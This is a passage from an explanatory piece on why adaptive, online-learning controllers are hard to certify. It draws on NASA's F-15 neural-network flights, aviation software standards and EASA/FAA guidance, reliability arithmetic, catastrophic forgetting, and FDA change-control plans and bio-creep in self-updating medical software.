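After the flights, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The largest contributor to the strange roll response was a weight in the pitch network that multiplied a roll command. It had grown to 0.33. This reduced the unwanted pitching during rolls, as intended, but also distorted how the aircraft rolled.

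A weight in the roll network could have corrected the distortion. In the model, moving it from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 restored a normal response, with no apparent drawback. In flight it stayed near −0.15 because the roll errors were inside the dead zone, too small to trigger an update even while the pilot was struggling with the oscillation. The engineers had set the dead zones using a healthy aircraft rather than an impaired one like this.

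Every weight had followed the update law correctly, but the engineers had not foreseen the combination of weights that caused the problem. Checking each weight against a permitted range would not have revealed it, because both values were within their limits.

The result also depended on who was flying. Both pilots faced the same jam at 2 degrees, but the networks ended up with different weights for each pilot, and the aircraft had the strange roll response with only one set of weights. The diagonal stick movements may have contributed, because they made the roll and pitch signals that the networks learned from rise and fall together. An authority has to consider how different pilots will handle even a frozen controller, but for one that learns in flight it would also have to consider how each pilot's handling changes the controller.

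### The redesigned networks

Burken and colleagues found a deeper problem in the choice of inputs. One input was based on the output of the conventional corrector, which the controller calculated from the tracking error. The learning signal came from the same error, so it usually had the same sign as the input. The update law multiplies the two, so an error of 4 with an input of 1 and an error of −4 with an input of −1 both give 4. The weight therefore tended to move in the same direction whether the nose was too low or too high.

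Together with the delay, this could start a vicious circle. When the pilot moved the stick, the delay produced an error, which made the weight grow. Eventually the gain became high enough to cause an oscillation, which produced more error and made the weight grow even faster. The oscillation could continue after the pilot stopped moving the stick. The dead zones and weight limits were partly meant to contain this cycle.

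The new version replaced the problematic input with one from the reference model. It had a single, smaller dead zone for each axis, and its yaw network learned from the sideways angle of the airflow. Another change made the weights shrink slightly at each step unless the errors kept them up. The system also learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres. For a single input, the new adaptation gain was

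G/(1 + RB²)

where R is a constant that the engineers choose. If G = 2 and R = 1, an input of 1 gives a gain of 1, but an input of 3 gives a gain of only 0.2.

With the stabilator jammed at trim, pilots banked the aircraft from one side to the other. The largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without learning, about the same or slightly worse with the original networks, and 7 with the new ones. In the formation task, the average ratings were 4 without learning, 5 with the original networks and 3 with the new ones.

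These results are encouraging, though Burken and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive rating would need more data. The engineers also made five changes at once, so it is impossible to tell from the flights which mattered most. And they made the changes after seeing what went wrong with this particular failure, a chance to redesign that an operator would not have if an aircraft lost part of a wing in flight.

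The original system needed so much tuning in the simulator that Bomben and colleagues thought this contradicted the promise of coping with unforeseen failures. The team also planned to include supersonic flight, but dropped this because of design difficulties and limited resources.

### Measuring confidence while the network learns

If the weights can't be set in advance, an alternative is to check continually how well the network has learned. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann propose calculating an error bar around the network's output during operation. The bar shows how precisely the data the network has seen determine its output, and a wide bar means that other outputs would also be plausible.

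The calculation uses Bayesian statistics, which treats a weight as a range of more and less likely values. Suppose the network has one weight, estimated at −0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.1 either way. For an input of 1, the output is −0.3 ± 0.1. For an input of 5, it is −1.5 ± 0.5, so the same weight can be precise enough for a gentle manoeuvre but not for a sharp one. A monitor could reject the network's contribution when the output's uncertainty becomes too large.

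This would help with a network that is still far from settled just after a failure. It would probably have helped less with Pilot B's oscillation, where the important roll weight barely moved because the dead zone discarded the errors that might have shown the weight was wrong. An error bar measures only how well the weights fit the data that reach them, so a separate check on how the whole aircraft behaves is needed to tell whether the pilot, the delay and the other two networks will work well together.

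### Simpler laws and smaller aircraft

NASA later used an F/A-18 to test adaptive laws that were simpler than the F-15's networks. The aircraft's research computers could simulate several combinations of control-surface failures and four levels of wing damage. Simpler laws were a sensible response to the trouble on the F-15 because they have fewer adjustable parameters, which leaves engineers fewer combinations of values to examine. However, a simple law can correct only the kinds of change that its few parameters represent.

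Neural-Fly, a drone controller that researchers at the California Institute of Technology published in 2022, divides learning differently between training and flight. Before flight, a larger network learns from flights in various winds which patterns of force the air can produce. In flight, the network stays fixed, and the drone adjusts only the coefficients that set how much of each pattern to include. The drone can adjust quickly because it has only these coefficients to learn.

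The division also makes the fixed network easier to examine, since engineers can test it like any other frozen network. But the coefficients still change in service, and they have the same role as the 23 weights in the F-15. No one was on board during Neural-Fly's tests, so the researchers could accept failures that the F-15 team had to prevent.

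## Civil aircraft and why approval stops at the frozen network

The X-15, the F-15 and Neural-Fly were research projects whose teams could accept risks that an airline could not. Before an aircraft may carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince an authority that the software is safe. The usual way is to follow DO-178C, an industry standard that the US organisation RTCA published in 2011. DO-178C does not ban software that changes its own parameters, but nearly all the evidence it requires concerns one unchanging version of the software.

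### The evidence behind an aircraft's software

The amount of evidence required depends on how bad a failure could be. The FAA explains that the five Design Assurance Levels correspond to failures that would be catastrophic, hazardous, major or minor, or would have no effect on safety. Level A, for catastrophic failures, requires the most evidence.

Suppose engineers are designing a yaw damper, which makes small rudder movements to stop the nose swinging from side to side. They calculate that a large movement at high speed could break the tail, so they require that the damper never move the rudder by more than 5 degrees (an invented figure). From this they derive a requirement that the software reduce any larger command to 5 degrees, and a programmer writes a line of code that does so.

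Under DO-178C, the engineers must be able to trace the 5-degree requirement to that line of code and back. If no requirement accounts for a line, they have to justify it or remove it, since it might do something nobody wanted. They write tests from the requirements. For example, they might simulate a swing that would normally need 7 degrees of rudder and check that the output is 5. They also measure how much of the code the tests run. At Level A, they must show that every condition in every decision can change that decision's outcome on its own. They record exactly which version passed, and only that version goes into the aircraft.

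Safety engineers also carry out a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they work out how each component could fail and what the aircraft would then do. If the damper's gyroscope sticks at 3 degrees per second, for example, they can calculate how far the software will hold the rudder over and decide whether the pilot would cope.

### What a frozen network already breaks

Even a network that never changes in service fits this scheme badly. The FAA notes that developers of a learned system cannot derive its detailed requirements from the higher-level ones. A network may have thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and none of them corresponds to a requirement such as "no more than 5 degrees".

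Measuring how much of the code the tests exercised doesn't help either. A network runs the same few lines of multiplication and addition for every input, so one test can exercise nearly all of them while showing engineers almost nothing about how the network responds to other inputs. Failure analysis is also harder, and the FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify the anomalous behaviour at all.

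The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a partial replacement, called "learning assurance", in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). Learning assurance moves much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training. Engineers define in detail the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data are correct and represent those conditions, and show that the network performs well enough on data that were not used to train it. The FAA and NASA are exploring a different framework called Overarching Properties. Under this framework, the manufacturer would argue that its engineers understood what the system was supposed to do, that the system does it, and that anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA considers the last of these the largest challenge for AI.

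Neither approach is mature. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that it would at first accept no machine-learning components rated Level A or B, even those trained on examples with known right answers. It would accept networks trained without such answers only at Level D. EASA would therefore not at first approve even a frozen network for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

Unreadable weights and unrepresentative training data are good reasons to be cautious about neural networks, but they don't justify treating online learning differently, because a frozen network would have the same problems.

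### What changes when the weights keep moving

With a frozen network, engineers can trace the 5-degree requirement to a test result, though not to a particular weight. They might run the network on two million simulated flight conditions and find that the command never exceeds 5 degrees. The network in the aircraft is the one they tested, so the result still applies years later. If the weights change, the result applies only to the old network. The engineers could repeat the tests, but the new result would apply only until the next update.

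Keeping a record of the approved version also becomes much harder. NASA's F-15 updated its weights 80 times a second, or up to 288,000 sets of weights an hour. A recorder could store them all, but nobody could examine them before they took effect. Two aircraft with the same part number could respond differently to the same gust, so a fault investigators found in one might not exist in the other.

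The effect on failure analysis is less obvious. Suppose a wet connector makes the yaw damper's gyroscope give false readings for ten minutes before it recovers. A frozen network gives wrong outputs for those ten minutes, but a network that learns online can adjust its weights to fit the false readings and keep giving wrong outputs afterwards. A mechanic who then tests the gyroscope will find nothing wrong with it. Safety engineers therefore have to consider every temporary fault that could have occurred earlier, as well as the faults present at a given moment.

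Continued learning also affects backup computers. Aircraft often run the same calculation on several computers and disconnect one that disagrees with the others. If each computer learns from its own sensors, small differences in the readings can lead to different weights, and healthy computers may start to disagree. Computers that learn from the same data can all learn the same mistake. Similarly, the X-15's two gain computers could make the same error if they received the same saturated signal.

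The FAA describes the general danger as a system adapting in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile. It also expects that engineers will need new ways to handle systems that learn inaccurate information, or information that holds only in unusual circumstances.

### Three billion hours without a failure

If a learning controller has flown for years without a dangerous failure, its safety record may seem to make this analysis, and any understanding of its weights, unnecessary.

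Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it gets through n hours without failing is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in n hours would be less than 5%. Engineers call 3/n the 95% upper bound. After 3,000 hours without a failure, this bound is one failure per 1,000 hours.

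The target for the most critical systems is about one failure per billion hours. Setting 3/n to one in a billion gives n = 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to log those hours, and would have to carry passengers on an unproven system while doing so.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined ways to avoid such a long test and concluded that none of them works. One is to have separate teams write several versions of the software, so that the system fails only if all of them fail together. If each version fails once per 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes on the same difficult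 problems. To show that the failures are independent, engineers would have to test for joint failures, which takes about as long as the original test.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect if that person starts with no particular view of the failure rate. After T hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

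T/(T + s)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 hours without one. The chance of completing a single ten-hour flight without a failure is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%, which would mean roughly one failure in every hundred flights. Someone could reasonably be more confident because the engineers designed the system carefully, but most of that confidence would come from the design evidence and very little from the test.

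All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Suppose instead that it flies m₁ hours with one set of weights, m₂ hours with the next, and so on, and that each set has its own failure rate. The probability of a clean record is then

P(no failures) = e^(−(λ₁m₁ + λ₂m₂ + … + λₖmₖ))

The same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/n, but now on the average failure rate of all the sets of weights that have flown. The bound does not cover λₖ₊₁, the failure rate of the next set. Even after 3 million hours without a failure, a fleet could learn weights that cause a failure every ten hours.

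Online learning can make a network less safe even if each update is tiny. A single update often leaves the network almost as safe as before, but 80 updates a second can soon add up to a large change, and even a small change matters a great deal if the system was already close to instability.

A better reply is that a frozen network's record can also go out of date. A fixed engine controller's good record on new engines is less relevant once the engines are worn. If an adaptive controller compensates for the wear, the engine and controller together may behave more like they did when the engine was new. However, someone has to show that the controller does this without making anything else worse, and the hours flown before the wear aren't evidence of that.

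### Catastrophic forgetting

A network can lose an ability while learning something unrelated, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In an early experiment, reported in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 1 + 6. When they then trained it on the 17 that include a 2, it soon lost most of what it had learned about the ones.

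The traffic lights from earlier show why this happens. Their network gave a pause of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ seconds, and both weights started at 1. Learning from dry afternoons reduced w₁, which also shortened the pause on wet roads to less than the required 2.8 seconds. The same network could have handled both conditions. With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, the pause at 20 metres per second would be 1 second on a dry road and 3 seconds on a wet one. But the learning rule only reduced the error on incoming data, which all came from dry roads, and dry readings never change w₂ because its input is 0 on a dry road.

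A common remedy is replay, in which the system stores some old examples and keeps training on them. Suppose that after each dry reading, the lights also train on a stored wet example with a target of 3 seconds. The dry update lowers w₁ to 0.8, as before, and the wet-road pause falls to 2.6 seconds. The error on the stored example is 3 − 2.6 = 0.4, so:

- w₁ becomes 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.88
- w₂ becomes 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.04

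The wet-road pause is now 0.88 × 2 + 1.04 = 2.8 seconds, which just meets the specification. But after a second pair of updates it is 2.75 seconds, which is too short. If the pairs of updates continue for long enough, the weights settle at 0.5 and 2, and both pauses are right. Along the way, the lights have a pause that is too short for some time. That would not matter in a laboratory, where engineers can wait until training has finished, but drivers at a real junction would be relying on the lights throughout.

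Replay also preserves performance only in conditions for which someone thought to store examples. An aircraft controller would need examples of icing, engine failure and many other rare situations, and it would have to keep retraining on them during ordinary flights.

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to manage the problem in software meant to track aircraft on carrier decks and at airports. The framework combined several image-recognition networks with a manager that picked the best answer. Separate components predicted when the system might fall below its minimum performance, compared its actual performance with the requirements, and retrained the networks. In simulations with changing images, the framework could often detect images unlike its training images, and could detect when the classifier was no longer performing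 safely. Retraining also let the classifier work in a wider range of conditions. These results are encouraging for image recognition, where the system may be able to stop and retrain. They are weaker evidence about a network that moves control surfaces, because a few seconds of bad performance could do damage before retraining began.

### The study for the FAA

In a 2016 study, Wilkinson and colleagues examined whether existing software standards could cover systems that adapt. NASA engineers surveyed the technology, and a Honeywell team then compared it with the standards.

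According to Wilkinson and colleagues, adaptive systems had worked effectively in industrial plants and guided missiles, but civil aviation had not used them at all. They also describe expert systems, programs that automate procedures people already know, which aviation was using safely as advisers. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had supported research into a neural network that would recognise and diagnose abnormal events in air traffic management. Diagnosing an event for a human is very different from retuning the flight controls, so these few examples provide little evidence about the hardest cases.

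The Honeywell team found so many varieties of adaptive system that it was "extremely difficult" to say how the standards would apply to them in general, but they thought it possible for a specific system. They therefore took one example controller and recorded how adaptation affected each objective of DO-178C. They also asked how engineers could predict and verify the controller's output.

The study's main remedy is to begin with the whole system rather than its software. It proposes additional safety objectives at the system level and makes recommendations for writing an adaptive system's requirements and verifying that the system meets them.

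The F-15 shows why this could help. Engineers could have required that the aircraft's nose settle within a certain time after a stick movement, for every type of damage on a list, and that requirement would have stayed the same while the network's weights changed. They could not have specified in advance what the pitch network should output, because that depended on the damage and on everything the network had learned so far. The requirement on the aircraft's response is harder to verify, because engineers have to test the learning, the aircraft and the pilot together. They also have to write the list of damage, although a large part of the reason for using a learning controller was to cope with damage nobody foresaw.

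Wilkinson and colleagues describe their work as a preliminary examination, and it does not give manufacturers a method for getting a certificate.

### Certifying the learning instead of the result

If the weights cannot stay fixed, an authority might be able to certify the process that changes them. The FAA says the assurance would then have to be part of either the learning process or the operating environment.

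This can work for a small enough network. In the traffic-light example, engineers could prevent w₁ from falling below 0.9 and w₂ from falling below 1. The wet-road pause at 20 metres per second could then never be shorter than 2 × 0.9 + 1 = 2.8 seconds, and this one calculation would cover every set of weights the system could reach. But the dry-road pause could never fall below 1.8 seconds, even if the junction was always clear after 1 second, so the limits that keep the lights safe would also remove most of the benefit of learning.

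This gets much harder as weights are added. On the F-15, the strange roll response came from a combination of two weights that were each within their limits. To look for bad combinations, engineers could set each of the 23 weights to its lowest, middle or highest value and simulate a flight for every combination. That would take 3²³, or about 94 billion, simulations. At one second per simulation, a single computer would need about 3,000 years. Ten thousand computers could finish in less than four months, but the simulations could not include real pilots, whose reactions were part of the problem. With a thousand weights, no number of computers could simulate every combination.

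Engineers could instead try to prove that the learning rule never leads to a dangerous result. The stability proof for the F-15's networks was an attempt at part of this, but it depended on conditions that a damaged aircraft might not meet.

The engineers could also test a sample of possible learning histories. Each simulated system would start with the same weights, experience a different series of flights, and then take a full set of tests. By the same arithmetic as before, if 3,000 histories produce no dangerous network, the 95% upper bound is one dangerous network per 1,000 histories. To lower the bound to one in a million, they would need 3 million histories with no dangerous network. This is feasible if the simulation is fast, and the results could be useful evidence for a less critical function. But the bound applies only if the aircraft's real experiences are like the simulated ones,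 and it is hard to simulate experiences that nobody has foreseen.

*Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) discusses another proposal, which is to do some of the checking during operation instead of before it. In its simplest form, the system would calculate new weights, check them automatically, and use them only if they passed. The traffic lights could do this easily. Before adopting w₁ = 0.8, they would calculate a wet-road pause of 2.6 seconds, which fails the check, and keep the old weights.

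In effect, this turns a learning system into a rapid series of frozen ones, so it can update only as fast as the checks run. The F-15 had 12.5 milliseconds between updates, which is too short for a serious set of flight simulations. The system could update less often, but a badly damaged aircraft may not stay in the air for long. The check also needs a model of the aircraft to predict the effect of the new weights, and that model is wrong after damage. If the new weights fail the check, the system has to fall back on the old ones, which may be even less suitable. The proposal is much more promising for slow changes such as engine wear, because a check could run overnight and the old weights would still be tolerable in the meantime.

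Engineers could also check the network's commands rather than its weights, with a fixed monitor that overrides dangerous commands before they take effect. They would then mainly have to convince an authority that the monitor works.

### Functions that already adjust themselves

Aircraft have long carried software that adjusts some of its own numbers in flight. A navigation system can compare the position it calculates from its gyroscopes with the position from satellites. If the two drift apart in a consistent way, it estimates how much a gyroscope is misreading and subtracts that amount from then on. An autopilot may gradually build up a correction because the aircraft is slightly heavier on one side. Authorities therefore accept some software that changes in operation in response to data nobody had when it was approved.

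The objection can be taken further, because a learning controller is itself a fixed program. The code that multiplies an error by an input and adds the result to a weight never changes, so engineers can trace it to requirements, test it and give it a part number. The weights are just values in the computer's memory, like the autopilot's correction. On this view, online learning doesn't violate DO-178C.

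This is true of the code, but it doesn't make the system easier to approve. The engineers still have to show that the aircraft behaves acceptably for every value the memory could contain. They can do this for the gyroscope because the estimated error is a single number with a physical meaning, and the manufacturer knows roughly how large it can get. If the estimate goes outside that range, the gyroscope is probably broken and the system can stop using it. Engineers can also calculate how the largest permitted error would affect the aircraft's position.

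For a network with thousands of weights, they usually can't say which values are reasonable or what a given combination would do. This is a difference of degree, so a network with two or three weights, narrow limits and little control authority might be no harder to approve than the navigation system. But a small number of parameters doesn't by itself make a system safe. The MH-96 adjusted only three gains, each with an obvious physical meaning, but it had enough authority over the tail surfaces to help break up the aircraft.

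Machine learning has also entered civil aviation without online learning. The FAA gives the example of ACAS X, the newer standard for the system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its developers used machine learning to replace scenario-based rules with weighted models of risk. The resulting tables are fixed before they go into an aircraft, so ACAS X is not a precedent for a system that rewrites its tables after each encounter.

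### Where the rules stand

In its July 2024 roadmap, the FAA called methods for assuring learning AI "a lower priority" and said more research was needed before focused work on them could begin. It expected the subject to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. It thought the US and other authorities might agree on methods for highly critical systems with frozen networks within three to five years. It also suggested that systems that keep learning might need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

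The roadmap does not forbid applications. The FAA handles early AI projects individually, setting out the criteria for each in papers, and encourages companies to begin with less critical functions. It suggests gaining experience with experimental aircraft and small drones. On a small drone, Level D may be enough even for a system that could cause loss of control.

The European position is more explicit. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper covers offline learning, with the model "frozen" at the time of approval, and excludes online learning from its scope. EASA also describes the paper as guidance that is not yet definitive. A manufacturer whose controller keeps learning in service would therefore have no agreed list of objectives to work towards.

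EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into formal rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the agency was moving towards these more specific requirements. EASA's own summary of the notice does not mention online learning, so it gives no sign that the agency has dropped the exclusion in Issue 02.

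EASA (2026) announced that a new draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, adds more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present, and techniques such as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, guided by rewards. This learning need not happen online, because a network can do all its trial and error in a simulator and then fly with frozen weights. The announcement does not mention learning in service. Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) still called the document "Proposed Issue 03".

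European and US industry groups have also been writing a joint standard for AI in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The FAA listed it in 2024 as a standard for learned AI and gave no publication date. As of October 2026, publication of a final version is unconfirmed. Even a finished standard with that scope would help only manufacturers of frozen networks.

The first European approvals will probably be for fairly modest functions. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names systems that warn pilots when the aircraft may run off the end of a runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Manufacturers can improve such functions by installing tested updates, without online learning.

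## Medical devices and machinery, where the law approves some changes in advance

An aircraft manufacturer can retrain a frozen network on the ground, but it then needs approval for the new version. US law instead lets makers of medical devices describe certain future changes when they first apply for approval, and later make those changes without applying again. This suits software that reads scans, because hospitals keep producing new scans to learn from and an update can usually wait a few weeks for testing.

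### From locked algorithms to change plans

In April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper that contrasted "locked" and "adaptive" algorithms. A locked algorithm, like a frozen network, always gives the same output for the same input, while an adaptive one keeps learning. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) points out that until then the FDA had approved only locked algorithms and had reviewed later updates separately.

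The discussion paper proposed that a manufacturer submit a list of the changes it expected to make, together with a protocol for making them safely. Congress turned the idea into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (§ 360e–4 of the U.S. Code). Under this section, a change needs no new application if it is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has already approved. The section applies to every kind of medical device, with or without AI, and the device has to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes.

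Section 515C also restricts which version of a device can serve as a comparison for new ones. Many US devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, the manufacturer of the new device must show equivalence to the version that the FDA originally reviewed, not one since changed under the plan. Otherwise, a competitor could compare its device with software that the FDA had never examined.

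The FDA explained how it would apply the law to AI in a final guidance document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's August 2025 version is the current one. Its recommendations are not binding, and manufacturers do not have to submit a plan at all. If they do, the plan should have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach.
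- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update, with pass marks set in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

A manufacturer will probably need a new application if it makes an unlisted change, or makes a listed one without following the protocol. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) therefore advises companies to make changes exactly as planned.

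### A plan for a device that reads images

The FDA's webinar on the recommendations, *Final Guidance* (2025), gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to work faster, provided that its sensitivity (the share of real lesions it highlights) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it does not highlight) stay above set levels.

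In the example, retraining makes the software 20% faster, and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's. The manufacturer can install the new version without applying to the FDA, but must document the change. If the manufacturer also wants customers to use a different dose of the imaging drug, it needs a new application, because the plan did not include that change.

The webinar does not give the pass marks, but invented ones can show how such a test might work. Suppose the original version finds 94% of lesions. The plan requires every new version to find at least 90%, with 95% confidence, in a test on 400 lesions that played no part in training. A faster candidate finds 368 of them, or 92%. This is above 90%, but the candidate may have been lucky with those 400 lesions. The standard error, which measures the likely effect of luck, is √(0.92 × 0.08/400), or about 0.0136.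 The lowest sensitivity that is still reasonably compatible with the result is

0.92 − 1.645 × 0.0136 ≈ 0.898

This is just below 90%, so the candidate fails. Another candidate finds 372 lesions, or 93%. The same calculation gives about 90.9%, so this candidate passes. The manufacturer would then test specificity in a similar way.

The plan would also need to specify where the test images come from, who decides what counts as a lesion, and how hospitals will learn about the update. Reusing the same 400 lesions would be a mistake, because if the manufacturer tries dozens of mediocre candidates on them, one will eventually pass by luck. The methods that Feng and colleagues suggest avoid this by testing each model only on data that arrive after the manufacturer has proposed it.

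### Changes that a device makes by itself

A change plan need not involve online learning. In the example, engineers retrain the software, test it and install a new frozen version. The FDA calls this a manual change. An automatic change, or "continuous learning", is one the software implements without human input, review or decisions, according to the National Law Review.

FDA staff confirmed in the webinar that a plan may include automatic changes. They said such changes are more complex to review and suggested that manufacturers set "guardrails" on how far the updates can go. They also recommended limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer could probably follow this recommendation with software that retrains itself overnight and installs the result only if it passes a set test, but following it would be much harder with a network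 that makes small adjustments all day, like the one in NASA's F-15.

The plan should also state whether a change is global (affecting every copy of the device) or local. With local changes, a device could adapt to one hospital's scanners and patients, but its good results there would no longer be strong evidence of how well the copies in other hospitals work.

As of October 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the FDA has authorised any device whose neural network retrains itself in use. An authorised change plan does not show that a device does this, because the plan may cover only manual updates.

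The FDA has, however, authorised devices that adjust simpler parameters in use. In May 2023 it announced that it had cleared the iLet, an insulin dosing system that starts with only the user's body weight and then adapts its doses to that person. The clearance shows that the FDA will accept self-adjustment even in a device that delivers a potentially dangerous drug without a human approving each dose. But the iLet is a conventional adaptive controller, not a neural network that retrains itself, so its clearance is little evidence of whether the FDA would accept thousands of changing weights.

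### How acceptable updates can add up to a worse device

An update can pass its test and still be slightly worse than the version it replaces, because the test has to allow some margin. If each version only has to come close to the previous one, these losses can add up. In drug development this is called bio-creep. Each new drug proves almost as good as the one before it, but after several rounds the latest drug may be much worse than the original.

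Feng and colleagues studied whether the same thing could happen to medical software. In their simulations, an update is acceptable if it raises sensitivity, specificity or both, and lowers neither by more than 5 percentage points. This allows useful trade-offs, such as catching more strokes but raising a few more false alarms.

Suppose that sensitivity and specificity both start at 80%. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25 points, and the next does the reverse:

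| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 80% | 80% |
| After one update | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| After two updates | 78.75% | 78.75% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the version just before it, but together the two updates lower both sensitivity and specificity. After 16 such updates, both would be 70%.

This could happen without any bad intent. A manufacturer might make its software cheaper by using fewer measurements, or repeatedly fit its models too closely to the training data. Feng and colleagues therefore allowed the simulated manufacturer to propose any model it liked and asked which approval policy would cope best. They compared six:

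- "Fixed" never allows an update.
- "Blind" allows every update.
- "Reset" compares each proposed model with the version now in use.
- "Baseline" compares it with the original version.
- "BAC" compares it with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- "BABR" makes the same comparisons but allows more attempts after a clear improvement.

In one simulation, the manufacturer proposed models that traded sensitivity against specificity as in the table above, over 200 time steps. In another, the proposed models improved for 15 steps, then alternately got worse and better for ten steps at a time. In a third, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of data, so the updates were usually improvements. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. The average results for sensitivity were:

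| Policy | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Decline and improvement: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | no better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Under Reset, bio-creep had lowered both sensitivity and specificity by about 7 points by the end of the first simulation, even though every update had passed a statistical test. Baseline prevented most of this loss but did badly in the second simulation. After the device had improved from about 70% to 80%, Baseline approved a model that had slipped back to 75%, because it was still better than the original.

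BAC and BABR prevented both problems because a new model had to be acceptable compared with all earlier approved versions, including the best one. They also limit the risk of approving bad models by chance, which grows with repeated testing. If 16 independent tests each have a 5% chance of passing a bad model, the chance that at least one bad model passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. BAC allows 0.2 expected bad approvals over a window of 15 time steps. If 16 tests share this allowance equally, each may have only a 1.25% chance of a wrong approval. When old tests drop out of the window, their share becomes available for new tests. BABR also increases the allowance when the manufacturer shows that a new model is clearly better than the previous benchmark.

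The third simulation shows the drawback of this caution. When most updates were improvements, Blind had the highest average sensitivity because it never delayed a good one, and Fixed did far worse than the others. A device that is never updated can therefore also harm patients, by missing cases that an updated version would catch. But the simulation probably exaggerates this harm, because the original model had learned from only 20 cases, far fewer than a manufacturer would normally use.

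The FDA's guidance is closest to Baseline. The impact assessment should compare each changed version with the unchanged one and show that the device remains as safe and effective. That protects patients from a device worse than the one the FDA reviewed, but it does not by itself stop a later update from undoing an earlier improvement. Under the imaging plan above, if one update raised sensitivity from 94% to 98%, a later one could lower it to 93% and still pass. The manufacturer could fix this by raising the pass mark after each proven improvement.

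### When the patients change

BAC and BABR work only if past data are a good guide to future patients. Feng and colleagues also simulated a case in which past data were a poor guide because the models' accuracy rose and fell over time. Each proposed model was worse on average than the one in use but looked better at certain moments, and BAC sometimes approved one at such a moment. Average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 68.7% with BAC and 71.2% with no updates.

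For example, a new model for detecting pneumonia might do well during a winter flu epidemic and badly for the rest of the year. If the manufacturer tests it only in winter, the new model could replace one that is better overall. Testing it on more winter patients would measure its winter performance more precisely, but wouldn't show how well it works in other seasons.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier protections against bio-creep assume the pattern in the data stays the same, and looks for approval policies that also work when it shifts. The assumption is a serious limitation because a change in patients or equipment is one of the main reasons for updating a model. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic policy handles updates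 in between.

### When a device changes the data it learns from

A device can also cause the change in the data. Suppose a hospital uses software to warn doctors about patients who are likely to deteriorate. Of 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results, 40 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The software warns the doctors, who treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The hospital's records show that only 10 of the 100 deteriorated.

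If the software retrains on these records without taking the extra treatment into account, it learns that the pattern means a 10% risk instead of 40%. If it gives warnings only above 20%, it will stop warning doctors about such patients. Without a warning, the doctors may not treat them in time, and 40 in 100 will deteriorate again. This is a feedback loop, because the software's correct warnings led to the treatment that made its new training data misleading.

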